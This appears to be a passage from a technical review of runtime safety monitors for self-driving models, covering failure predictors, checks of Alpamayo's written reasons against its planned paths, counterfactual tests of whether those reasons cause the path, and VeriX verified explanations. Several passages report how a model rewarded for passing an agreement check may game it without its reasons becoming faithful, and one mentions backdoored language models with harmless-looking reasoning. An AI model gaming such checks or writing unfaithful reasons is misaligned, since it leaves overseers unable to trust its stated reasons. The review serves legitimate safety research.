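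Part of the discrepancy may come from how the researchers built the ensembles. When the driving network was faulty, Ayerdi and colleagues used ten networks with the same fault, which could all agree on the wrong steering. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake. This difference does not explain the poor result in bad weather. The choice of threshold may have mattered there, because Ayerdi and colleagues set theirs 10 percent above the highest score in normal driving. The case for ensembles is therefore less settled than the retest suggests.

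The monitors' speed also depends on the vehicle. Ayerdi and colleagues ran them on a small rover whose camera took ten images a second, which left 100 ms to process each one. An ensemble of ten slightly exceeded this limit, and dropout took 175 ms.

### An unusual frame is not a broken constraint

A ThirdEye alarm means a score from the last second was higher than about 95 percent of scores in normal driving. It does not refer to a lane, a gap or a traffic light. The simulator test linked the alarm to one constraint, staying on the track, but only by checking afterwards whether the car had left it. The alarm also gives no reason, whereas some newer driving models write out their reasons, which a monitor can compare with the planned path.

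Suppose a car habitually drives five metres behind the vehicle in front, and the recordings of "normal" driving include this behaviour. Its heat maps will look typical and ThirdEye will raise no alarm, even though the RSS rule may require more than 50 metres. Conversely, the first snowfall may trigger constant alarms even if the car is driving well.

Ayerdi and colleagues measured false alarms of this second type. They distorted the rover's images or gave it a slightly faulty network, and recorded laps in which it still stayed on course. The mirror version of MarMot raised an alarm in 50 percent of the laps with distorted images on one circuit and 8 percent on the other. With slightly faulty networks, the figures were 53 and 23 percent. The ensemble raised no false alarms in laps with distorted images, but it raised them in 43 and 13 percent of laps with faulty networks.

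In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether unusual internal features predict failures in VAD, an end-to-end planner. They scored how unusual VAD's internal image features were compared with those from its training data. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's, or if it hit another road user when the human's did not. They measured how well the scores predicted failure using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.500 for camera features and 0.526 for features in VAD's overhead view.

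The link does appear in LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, where unusual overhead features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.729. A developer would need to establish the link for each model before relying on this type of alarm.

Advani and colleagues also trained monitors on examples of VAD's failures. A monitor that used the planner's internal features scored 0.844. A monitor that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.900, and adding the internal features did not improve it. This challenges ThirdEye's assumption that a monitor works better with information from inside the network, at least for this planner on recorded drives.

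The monitors predicted failure less well when it meant coming within 1 m of another road user, a condition that resembles a safety constraint. The best monitor scored 0.705 on this condition, compared with 0.818 for touching the edge of the road.

### Monitors trained to predict failures

Recent monitors give up ThirdEye's independence from failure data and learn directly from recorded failures. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, distinguish this task from "merely identifying an unusual scene". Their monitor reads the numbers with which an end-to-end model represents other road users, the car itself and the road. It gives each of these $N$ elements a risk score $\ell_n$ and combines the scores as

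$$g = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n}\right).$$

This lets one dangerous element stand out. If nine elements score −5 and one scores 5, their plain average is −4, but $g$ is about 2.7.

Liang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. On three driving models in simulation, its AUROC was between 0.833 and 0.868. With false alarms in up to 5 percent of harmless frames, it warned before 50 to 73 percent of failures. Reading the representations increased the running time of one model by 2.67 percent.

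They chose those thresholds on the test routes, which inflates the results. With thresholds fixed beforehand, a simpler monitor that detects abrupt changes of plan did better on one model, catching 60 percent of failures compared with 44 percent. SRP learns separate scores for collisions with road users, collisions with objects, and violations of traffic rules or the route. These could indicate which type of constraint is at risk, but the live alarm uses only the combined score.

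*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system. It uses ten consecutive frames of output from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules to estimate whether the car will collide within three seconds. Before deployment, it searches for simulated situations in which its predictions are wrong and retrains on them. The table compares the retrained monitor with three others, each tuned to a target false alarm rate of 5 percent of safe frames.

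| Monitor | Precision, highway cut-in | Recall, highway cut-in | Precision, intersection | Recall, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye | 23.5% | 53.9% | 55.8% | 77.6% |
| SelfOracle | 16.0% | 30.6% | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| RSS | 15.9% | 31.8% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| Time to collision | 12.9% | 23.1% | 32.5% | 21.6% |

Before retraining, EvoEye's recall was 47.0 percent for cut-ins and 76.3 percent at the intersection, so most of its advantage came from the module signals rather than the search. That initial version warned 2.3 to 2.5 seconds ahead on average and took 6.26 ms on a processor, well within Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 ms. Its advantage depends on how many warnings in a row are required. SelfOracle caught 97 percent of the cut-in collisions and EvoEye 81 percent when one frame was enough, but the figures fell to 12 and 35 percent when ten consecutive warnings were needed.

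RSS is the only monitor in the table that bases its alarm on an explicit rule about safe distances. Its recall is low partly because Cheng and colleagues gave it speeds and positions from Apollo's own perception module, which contained errors. They also adjusted its safety margins to reach the target rate of false alarms. The comparison scores every monitor on whether a collision follows, but a car can break a distance rule without colliding. Some RSS alarms counted as false may therefore have correctly identified an unsafe gap.

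## Alpamayo: written reasons checked against the planned path

Most tests of driving models that write a reason for every plan have used NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. These are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce text and a planned path. The text is usually one sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and the path covers the next 6.4 seconds.

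Such a sentence is a local explanation, and it could help to verify a safety constraint in two ways. If the sentence is right about the scene, a monitor could use it as a specification for the path and raise an alarm when the path deviates from it. An engineer could also take the stated reason as the cause of the path and expect the car to stop for other pedestrians for the same reason, but this inference requires the sentence to be faithful.

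### How the reason and the path are connected

In *Alpamayo-R1*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 700,000 video segments to teach the first Alpamayo model to write reasons. Each segment came with a decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or changing lanes), the factors behind the decision, and a sentence linking the two. Human annotators first watched two seconds of video and listed whatever might affect the driver. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the decision the driver had made, and wrote a sentence using only the factors on their list. This order stops a sentence from citing something that had not yet happened when the driver acted. GPT-5 and similar models wrote most of the sentences, and people verified about a tenth. An observer still supplies the driver's supposed reason, a practice that Omeiza and colleagues criticised in earlier driving datasets.

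The finished model produces a plan in four steps:

1. A large language model, called the backbone, processes the camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. The backbone generates the reason one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random values for the car's acceleration and curvature at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. It refines them in five to ten rounds.
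4. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these values into positions on the road.

Each round of refinement follows the formula

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r),$$

where $a_t$ is the partly refined sequence, $\delta$ is the step size, $v$ is the action expert, $o$ stands for the images and recent motion, and $r$ is the reason. The reason can therefore influence the path. But the images also reach the action expert directly, so the network could learn to plan from the images and ignore the reason.

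Training with reasons did improve the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six planned paths was on average 0.87 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 m for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model with reasons left the road in 11 percent, and the paths-only model in 17 percent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

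### The training reward for agreement

After this imitation stage, Wang and colleagues noticed that a reason could contradict the path generated with it, so they added reinforcement learning. The model generates several outputs for the same scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One part of the score rates the reason from 0 to 5 against a reference sentence. Another part measures whether the reason agrees with the path. A program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended actions from the reason. This part of the score is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they differ or the program cannot interpret the reason.

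The table shows the effect on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Reason quality (0 to 5) | Agreement | Distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

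Rewarding the model only for good reasons made those reasons a worse guide to its planned path. A developer who checks only whether the sentences are sensible could therefore miss this loss of consistency. Adding the agreement reward fixed the problem, but close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.2 percent. They fell the most, to 3.7 percent, when the researchers also penalised unsafe paths directly. The model also gets the same agreement reward whether it changes the path or the sentence to make them match.

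### Released versions and their speed

Later papers disagree about whether Alpamayo-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, because the name covers more than one model. The results in the table come from the 0.5-billion-parameter research version. The version that NVIDIA released has about 10 billion parameters. The documentation in its code repository, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, states that this version was trained without reinforcement learning, so tests of it cannot show the effect of the agreement reward.

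NVIDIA released the model in December 2025 and later renamed it Alpamayo 1, according to the model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025). Panda and colleagues removed tennis rackets and traffic lights from this model. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, it is the same size but has a newer backbone, and its training did include reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 34 billion parameters, released in August 2026. The tests below concern R1 and 1.5, so their results may not hold for the newest model.

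Wang and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 ms per plan on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. This just meets the target of 100 ms, or ten plans per second. Generating a 40-token reason takes 70 ms of that time, and generating the path takes less than 9 ms. Without the reason, a plan takes 29 ms.

The released model appears to be much slower. z-lab's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, the page for a version with acceleration software, reports 704 ms per plan without the acceleration and 155 ms with it, on what appears to be the same type of card. Part of the difference may come from model size, which NVIDIA's timing table does not give. The released model also takes images from four cameras, while most experiments in the paper used two. NVIDIA's model cards describe using the released models in driving software "in the cloud", where this delay matters less than in a moving car.

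### Whether the reason can serve as a specification

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested whether a monitor could use the reasons as specifications. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives, and collected 150 pairs of a reason and a path. They counted a reason as reliable if

$$G \wedge S \wedge L,$$

which means that all three conditions hold. $G$ requires everything the reason cites to be visible in the scene. $S$ requires the manoeuvre to be safe, and $L$ requires the cited facts to justify it. The annotators did not use the path when judging the reason, so a good path could not make up for a bad sentence.

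Of the 150 reasons, 50 (33.3 percent) were unreliable. Of these, 43 cited something that the images did not support. One reason was to keep distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. Seven recommended something unsafe, such as moving left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. Six were incoherent. These counts add up to more than 50 because some reasons failed two conditions.

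Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. A reason can appear twice in the table because it may describe both speed and steering.

| Decision in the reason | Reliable reasons |
|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Keep a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

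The reasons were least reliable where the car has to judge gaps, lanes and the right of way, and many safety constraints concern these situations. Several of the samples are small, and Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so the rates do not predict how often a car would write an unreliable reason in ordinary traffic. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone, and a second checked ten pairs and agreed on nine.

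Yu and colleagues then checked whether each planned path matched its written reason. Of the 100 pairs with a reliable reason, 26 did not match. In some of these, the path keeps the car in its lane when the reason calls for a lane change, or only slows the car when the reason calls for a stop.

Seven of the 26 mismatches (27 percent) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matches (3 percent). If safety and agreement were unrelated, seven or more of the nine unsafe paths would be mismatches only about once in 1,000 tries. The link is therefore unlikely to be chance, although nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate its strength precisely.

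Even a reliable reason may be too vague to express a safety constraint. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" does not specify a distance, so at 20 m/s a gap of five metres could be consistent with it, while the RSS example requires 56.5 m. A developer whose monitor checks the path against the reason would still need a separate check for the exact distance.

### The lane-aware monitor

Language-model researchers have proposed similar checks. Severi and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, studied tampered models that act on a hidden trigger while their written reasoning looks harmless, and suggest comparing the reasoning with the final response. A driving monitor has to compare a sentence with a list of positions, which is harder because the sentence usually refers to lanes and other road users.

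Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The simplest converts both the reason and the path into labels such as "steer left" and raises an alarm unless the labels match. It follows NVIDIA's agreement reward as closely as the published description allows. This monitor caught only nine of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. If NVIDIA's program is similarly inaccurate, a model could earn the agreement reward on many paths that contradict its written reasons.

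The second monitor uses an AI model as a judge to score how well the reason agrees with the path's positions and speeds, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. This method handles varied wording, but the judge receives the car's movement only relative to its initial heading, so it can misclassify a bend in the road as a change of direction.

The lane-aware monitor adds the shape of the road. From a detailed map, it lists the routes that the car could follow and chooses the one that minimises

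$$\sum_k e_k^2,$$

where $e_k$ is the sideways distance between point $k$ on the path and the centre of the lane. It then gives these distances to the judge along with the original data. In one example, the reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The road itself curved right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, as the reason stated. One judge, Claude Opus 5.5, wrongly reported a mismatch without the lane data and correctly accepted the path with it.

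Yu and colleagues tested each version with four judges. They used the $F_1$ score, which gives equal weight to precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table also shows how the alarms relate to safety. The first row is for the setup without a judge, and the second is for a judge without lane data.

| Monitor | $F_1$ for mismatches | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
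|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 0.38 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only, Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 | not reported |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | not reported |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.102 s |

The lane data mattered more than the choice of judge. Even Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, outperformed Opus 5.5 when only Qwen had the lane data. The better version of SelfOracle, the monitor that checks for unusual camera images, flagged three of the nine unsafe paths and 16 safe ones. A monitor based on the two-second rule for following distance flagged four unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. Yu and colleagues regard both as simple reference points, and stronger monitors that do not use the written reason might do better.

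Most of the best monitor's false alarms about safety identified real mismatches between the written reason and the planned path. With Opus 5.5, the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms. Seven concerned unsafe paths, 14 concerned real but harmless mismatches, and four reported a mismatch where there was none. A better judge would therefore not remove most of the false alarms. A perfect judge would flag all 26 mismatches, including 19 where the path was safe.

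A developer can reduce the number of alarms by requiring two in a row. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised precision from 58 to 88 percent but lowered recall from 88 to 60 percent. The monitor can also raise an alarm only at a score of 1, which makes its alarms 77 to 88 percent precise, depending on the judge, but misses well over half of the mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting where an alarm triggers a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre.

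### Unsafe paths that the monitor cannot catch

If an unsafe path matches its written reason, there is no mismatch to detect. This was true of two of the nine unsafe paths, and of five of the 15 in a second set from unusually hazardous scenes. The lane-aware monitor flagged seven to ten of those 15 paths, depending on the judge, and had no clear advantage over the version without lane data.

The monitor also depends on someone removing the unreliable reasons first. Across all 150 pairs, 17 paths were unsafe, and the evaluation leaves out eight of them because their reasons were unreliable. Even a perfect check of reliable reasons would catch only seven of the 17. In a car, no annotator would sort the reasons, so a path that follows an invented reason would pass the check, and a path that sensibly departs from one would trigger an alarm. Yu and colleagues list automatic screening of reasons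 as future work.

The lane-aware monitor cannot directly check reasons about other road users either, because it receives only the car's own movement and the lane. In one case, the written reason was about keeping distance, and Qwen3.5-4B reported a mismatch because the car sped up slightly, from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s. The annotators considered the path consistent with the reason and safe. Qwen3.5-4B could not determine whether the gap was closing because it did not have the position of the vehicle ahead.

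### The monitor's speed

Alpamayo plans ten times a second in these tests, so a monitor that checks every plan has 100 ms for each. Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are far too slow because they generate hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering. DeepSeek needs 3.75 seconds per check, so it could check about one plan in 38, and Qwen could check one in 305. At 20 m/s, a car travels 75 m in 3.75 seconds, which is more than the minimum gap in the RSS example.

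Jev 1.14 comes close to the planning rate because it returns a probability for each possible score and generates no text. Its median check took 102 ms, but one in 20 took longer than 156 ms. It was the least accurate lane-aware judge, wrongly reporting a mismatch for 22 of the 74 paths that matched their reasons. The most accurate judge, Opus 5.5, has no reported time because it ran through a service that processes requests in batches.

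These times exclude preparing the lane data. DeepSeek and Jev ran on remote servers, so their times include network delays that a computer in the car would avoid. Yu and colleagues point out that consecutive plans overlap by several seconds, so checking every plan may be unnecessary, but it is still unknown how many a monitor can safely skip.

### Whether the reason causes the path

A match between the reason and the path does not show that the reason caused the path. The backbone could recognise a pedestrian and generate the right sentence while the action expert responds to the same images without using that sentence. To test whether the reason affects the path, a researcher has to change the reason and keep everything else the same.

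Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this intervention test on four models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They replaced each reason with an edited version and generated the path again from the same images and random seed. The edits included:

- deleting the reason;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
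- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right";
- negating the decision with a fixed template;
- inserting the decision from another scene.

Any change of wording might shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a) - D(a_P, a),$$

where $a$ is the original path, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, $a_P$ is the path after the paraphrase, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for the three models they ran on 349 recorded driving events.

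| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Negate the decision | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Insert another scene's decision | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA responded more to missing text than to most changes in the text's meaning. ORION, tested on another dataset, behaved similarly, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded substantially to all three changes of meaning, but its largest response was 19.46 percent of its response to blank cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reason and path are only weakly coupled.

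That conclusion depends on the comparison used. Blanking the cameras removes all visual information, so changing one sentence should have a smaller effect. Changing the written decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 m more than paraphrasing it did, which can be enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

A large response to an edited reason would not necessarily be desirable either. If someone changes the reason to "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is visible, a safe model should still stop. When it does, the camera input may be overriding the false text. But then an engineer could no longer treat the written reason as a full account of why the car stopped.

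The deletion results support the same conclusion. Removing Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed the path barely more than paraphrasing it did, although a wrong reason moved the path by more than half a metre. The correct reason may only repeat what the action expert can already get from the images. Writing reasons during training could still have improved the driving, as in NVIDIA's experiments, even if the model doesn't need a reason for each plan.

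Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning than R1. NVIDIA changed both the backbone and the final training between the two models, so this comparison cannot show which change was responsible. Manalu and colleagues describe the models as differing only in their final training, including reinforcement learning.

### Following the stated direction

Manalu and colleagues also looked at unedited reasons that mentioned moving left or right. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases (46 percent), no better than chance. R1's path did so in 59 of 121 cases. AutoVLA followed the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other.

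The figures for Alpamayo probably make it look worse than it is. The researchers judged whether each path went left or right by where it ended, apparently without correcting for the road's curve. The path around the rubbish bin would then count as a contradiction, because it nudged left but ended far to the right. This error is especially likely to affect small nudges within a lane. Yu and colleagues' annotators, who had the full video and an overhead view of each path, found that 74 percent of paths matched the written reasons. However, they considered only reliable reasons and included decisions about speed, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

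Despite this problem, AutoVLA shows why engineers need separate tests for whether a model's text agrees with its path and whether the text influences the path. Its paths usually went in the stated direction, but changing the meaning of the text had little effect on them. The text and path probably agree because both depend on the same images. A consistency monitor would still be useful for such a model, because a mismatch would reveal an error in the text or the path, but an engineer could not use the text to learn what caused the steering.

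In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues left the text unchanged, removed the object named in the reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so they did respond to the scene, but the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one case, removing a truck changed Alpamayo-1.5's reason from nudging right to nudging left, but the path stayed almost the same. The researchers inspected these cases by hand and give no overall rate, so the experiment shows that the path can fail to follow the reason, but not how often this happens.

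### Why other studies reach different conclusions

Other studies of written reasons seem to contradict each other partly because they test different things. VLADriveBench (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests in the driving simulator CARLA. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, edits to the reason showed that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning causally shapes its actions, while ORION's only accompanies them. Manalu and colleagues likewise found that the meaning of the text affected Alpamayo 1.5 and had little effect on ORION. VLADriveBench tests whether there is an effect, while the comparison with blank cameras measures how large it is. Another difference is that VLADriveBench measures agreement on speeding up and slowing down, which bends in the road should affect less than agreement on left and right.

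Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) degraded the sensor images given to Alpamayo-R1 instead of editing its text. According to Yu and colleagues, the path changed 5.3 times as much when the reason also changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that this supports monitoring the reasons while the car drives. A changed reason may be a useful warning sign, but the result doesn't show that the changed reason caused the path to change. Heavier damage to the images could alter both outputs without either affecting the other.

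Song and colleagues tested whether a driving model needs to learn to write reasons. Manalu and colleagues report that Song's team trained models with and without written reasoning, images and other text inputs. Planning could remain strong without the reasoning, and even without the images, but got worse without the other text. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of planning. This does not show that Alpamayo's reasoning is a by-product, because a model trained with reasons may learn to plan differently from one trained without them. NVIDIA also found that training with reasons improved Alpamayo's paths.

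The most direct evidence for Alpamayo 1.5 shows that changing the written reason can change the planned path, although the cameras have far more influence. Neither result establishes that the factor named in an unedited reason was the one that led to the decision. A reason such as "stop for the red light" could make the car stop even if the backbone produced the word "stop" because the vehicle ahead was braking.

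### Training models to mean what they write

Several groups have tried to solve the problem during training, usually by rewarding agreement. WorkDrive (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model for roadworks, receives a reward when its stated steering action matches its path. These rewards resemble NVIDIA's and have the same limitation, because a reason can agree with the path without influencing it. They could also make monitoring harder, because a model rewarded for passing a particular check may learn to pass it without becoming more faithful, which would make that check less informative when the car is driving.

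*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that is faithful to how the model decides. In the paper's human evaluation of Alpamayo models, reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasons stayed the same or got worse, as Yu and colleagues report. Foutter and colleagues therefore trained a separate critic model to assess faithfulness and used its scores as a reward to retrain the driving model. The result depends on the critic, which could learn to score plausible reasons above faithful ones. Intervention tests on the retrained model would help detect this.

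Another approach is to use the text to choose movements after training. Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with a robot arm that handles objects on a table. Their system generates several possible sequences of movements, simulates the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to pick the one that best fits the robot's written plan. A different plan can therefore lead to a different movement. A car using this method would have to generate and compare several paths within its planning time, and a written plan based on a vehicle that isn't there would still lead it to choose the wrong path.

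## VeriX: explanations of single decisions that come with a proof

The intervention tests on Alpamayo covered a few edits to each written reason, and an untested edit might have had a different effect. For small networks, a formal explanation can rule out untested exceptions within a stated limit. It consists of a set of input features, such as pixels, and a proof that the output cannot change if those features keep their values and the others vary only within the limit. The explanation is still local, because the proof applies to a single input.

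In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) present a system that computes such explanations for image networks. They tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and pictures taken from a taxiing aircraft.

### The definition

Let $f$ be the network and $x$ the input. Let $A$ be the set of features in the explanation and $B$ the set of all other features. Then $A$ is a robust explanation if

$$\forall x':\; \big(x'_A = x_A \;\wedge\; \lVert x'_B - x_B\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\big) \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta.$$

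In words, if an altered image $x'$ matches the original on $A$ and differs by at most $\varepsilon$ at each pixel in $B$, the network's output for $x'$ must be within $\delta$ of its output for the original. The pixels in $B$ may all change at once and in any combination. For a classifier, $\delta$ is zero, so the label must stay the same. For a network that estimates a quantity such as a distance, the user sets $\delta$ to the largest acceptable change in the output.

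The set of all pixels meets this definition trivially, since nothing is left to vary. Wu and colleagues therefore call an explanation optimal only if every pixel in it is necessary. For each pixel in $A$, some change within $\varepsilon$ to that pixel and those in $B$ must alter the output by more than $\delta$. An optimal explanation is minimal, meaning that no single pixel can be dropped, but a different, smaller set might also meet the definition.

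### How a verifier checks infinitely many images

The definition covers infinitely many altered images, so testing them one by one cannot prove that an explanation meets it. VeriX instead uses a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for a whole range of inputs. Most of the experiments use a verifier called Marabou.

A common technique is to start with the range of each pixel and calculate the possible range of each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lead of the chosen label over every other label stays positive, the proof is complete. These ranges are often too wide because they ignore connections between neurons. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose that the lead of the chosen label is

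$$1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a),$$

where $a$ lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU term can reach 1, so the simple calculation gives a lowest possible lead of −0.5 and proves nothing. But the two terms can never be positive together. If the verifier treats $a \ge 0$ and $a < 0$ as separate cases, only one term remains in each, and the lead is always at least 0.5.

The number of cases can double with every neuron the verifier has to split, so in practice verifiers stop at a time limit and may return "unknown". VeriX then keeps the pixel in the explanation. This may make the explanation larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

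### The VeriX algorithm

VeriX computes an explanation in five steps:

1. Run the network on the image and record the output.
2. Set each pixel to zero in turn, or invert it, and measure how much the network's confidence in its output falls. This is the pixel's sensitivity.
3. Sort the pixels from least to most sensitive, and start with $A$ and $B$ empty.
4. Take the next pixel and use the verifier to check whether the output can change when this pixel and all those already in $B$ vary by up to $\varepsilon$.
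5. If the verifier proves that it cannot, add the pixel to $B$. Otherwise, add it to $A$. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no pixels are left.

When the output can change, the verifier usually returns an altered image that changes it. VeriX saves this counterexample as a counterfactual explanation, which requires no extra computation. If the verifier never runs out of time, every pixel in $A$ has a counterexample.

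### An example with four pixels

Suppose that a classifier looks at four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and reports a stop sign if the score

$$s = 8x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 2x_4 - 13.5$$

is positive. All four pixels have the value 1, so the score is 4.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each pixel may fall to 0.5, which lowers the score by 4, 2, 2 and 1 respectively. The least sensitive pixel is $x_4$, followed by $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are tied, and then $x_1$.

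| Pixel under test | Pixels that may vary | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | $x_4$ | 3.5 | Free to vary |
| $x_2$ | $x_4, x_2$ | 1.5 | Free to vary |
| $x_3$ | $x_4, x_2, x_3$ | −0.5 | Part of the explanation |
| $x_1$ | $x_4, x_2, x_1$ | −2.5 | Part of the explanation |

The explanation is $\{x_1, x_3\}$. As long as these two pixels stay at 1, the classifier reports a stop sign however the other two vary within the bound. The counterexample for $x_3$ is the image (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores −0.5.

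Any one of the four pixels could vary without changing the label if the other three stayed fixed, because the largest single loss is 4 and the score is 4.5. This is why VeriX tests each pixel together with those it has already freed. The order of testing also affects the size of the explanation. Starting with $x_1$ would free that pixel and leave $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, which has three pixels instead of two but is still minimal, since freeing any of them as well would allow the label to change.

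### Results on traffic signs

For the traffic-sign test, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the ten most common sign types in a German collection. It had two convolutional layers with four filters each and a layer of 20 neurons, and it classified 93.83 percent of test images correctly. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 percent of the brightness range, explanations contained 357 of the 1,024 pixels on average and took 854 seconds to compute. Testing the pixels in random order gave slightly larger explanations of 384 pixels.

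The explanations mostly covered the sign and left out its surroundings. They included the arrow on a "keep right" sign and the number on a 50 mph sign. For signs with irregular dark shapes, such as "road work", they included much of the white background instead.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that divides an image into segments and uses random tests to find segments that nearly always preserve the label. Anchors took 26 seconds per image and selected 558 pixels. When they combined each of 100 Anchors explanations with 1,000 other images, only 15 of the explanations preserved the label every time. In one case, the network labeled a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92 percent confidence.

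The same table lists VeriX explanations as 100 percent robust, but the comparison is uneven. That figure follows from the proof, which covers changes of up to 0.5 percent, and VeriX explanations might also fail with a completely new background. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison because it checks whether heuristic explanations meet the formal definition. On traffic signs, 17 percent of Anchors explanations and 6 percent of explanations from SIS, a similar method, met it.

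### Results on aircraft taxiing

The other safety-related test is an aircraft taxiing task. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline so that a controller can correct its position. The task resembles lane keeping, but the setting is much simpler than a city street. The network takes 27 by 54 pixel greyscale images and has layers of 20 and 10 neurons and a single output. Its average error is 0.824 m.

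With $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent, the explanations highlighted the centreline and the more distant line. They also included an area at the bottom of the image where the centreline would appear in other positions, so the absence of a line there mattered as well. Wu and colleagues show six examples but give no average explanation size. They measured computing times separately, on three test networks with $\varepsilon$ at 3 percent:

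| Network | Time per explanation, taxiing | Time per explanation, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 neurons | 115 s | 675 s |
| Two layers of 30 neurons | 387 s | 1,830 s |
| Two convolutional layers and 20 neurons | 8,815 s | 12,935 s |

The times in the last row come to about two and a half hours for a taxiing image and more than three and a half hours for a traffic sign, even though this network is tiny by current standards.

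### What the proof leaves open

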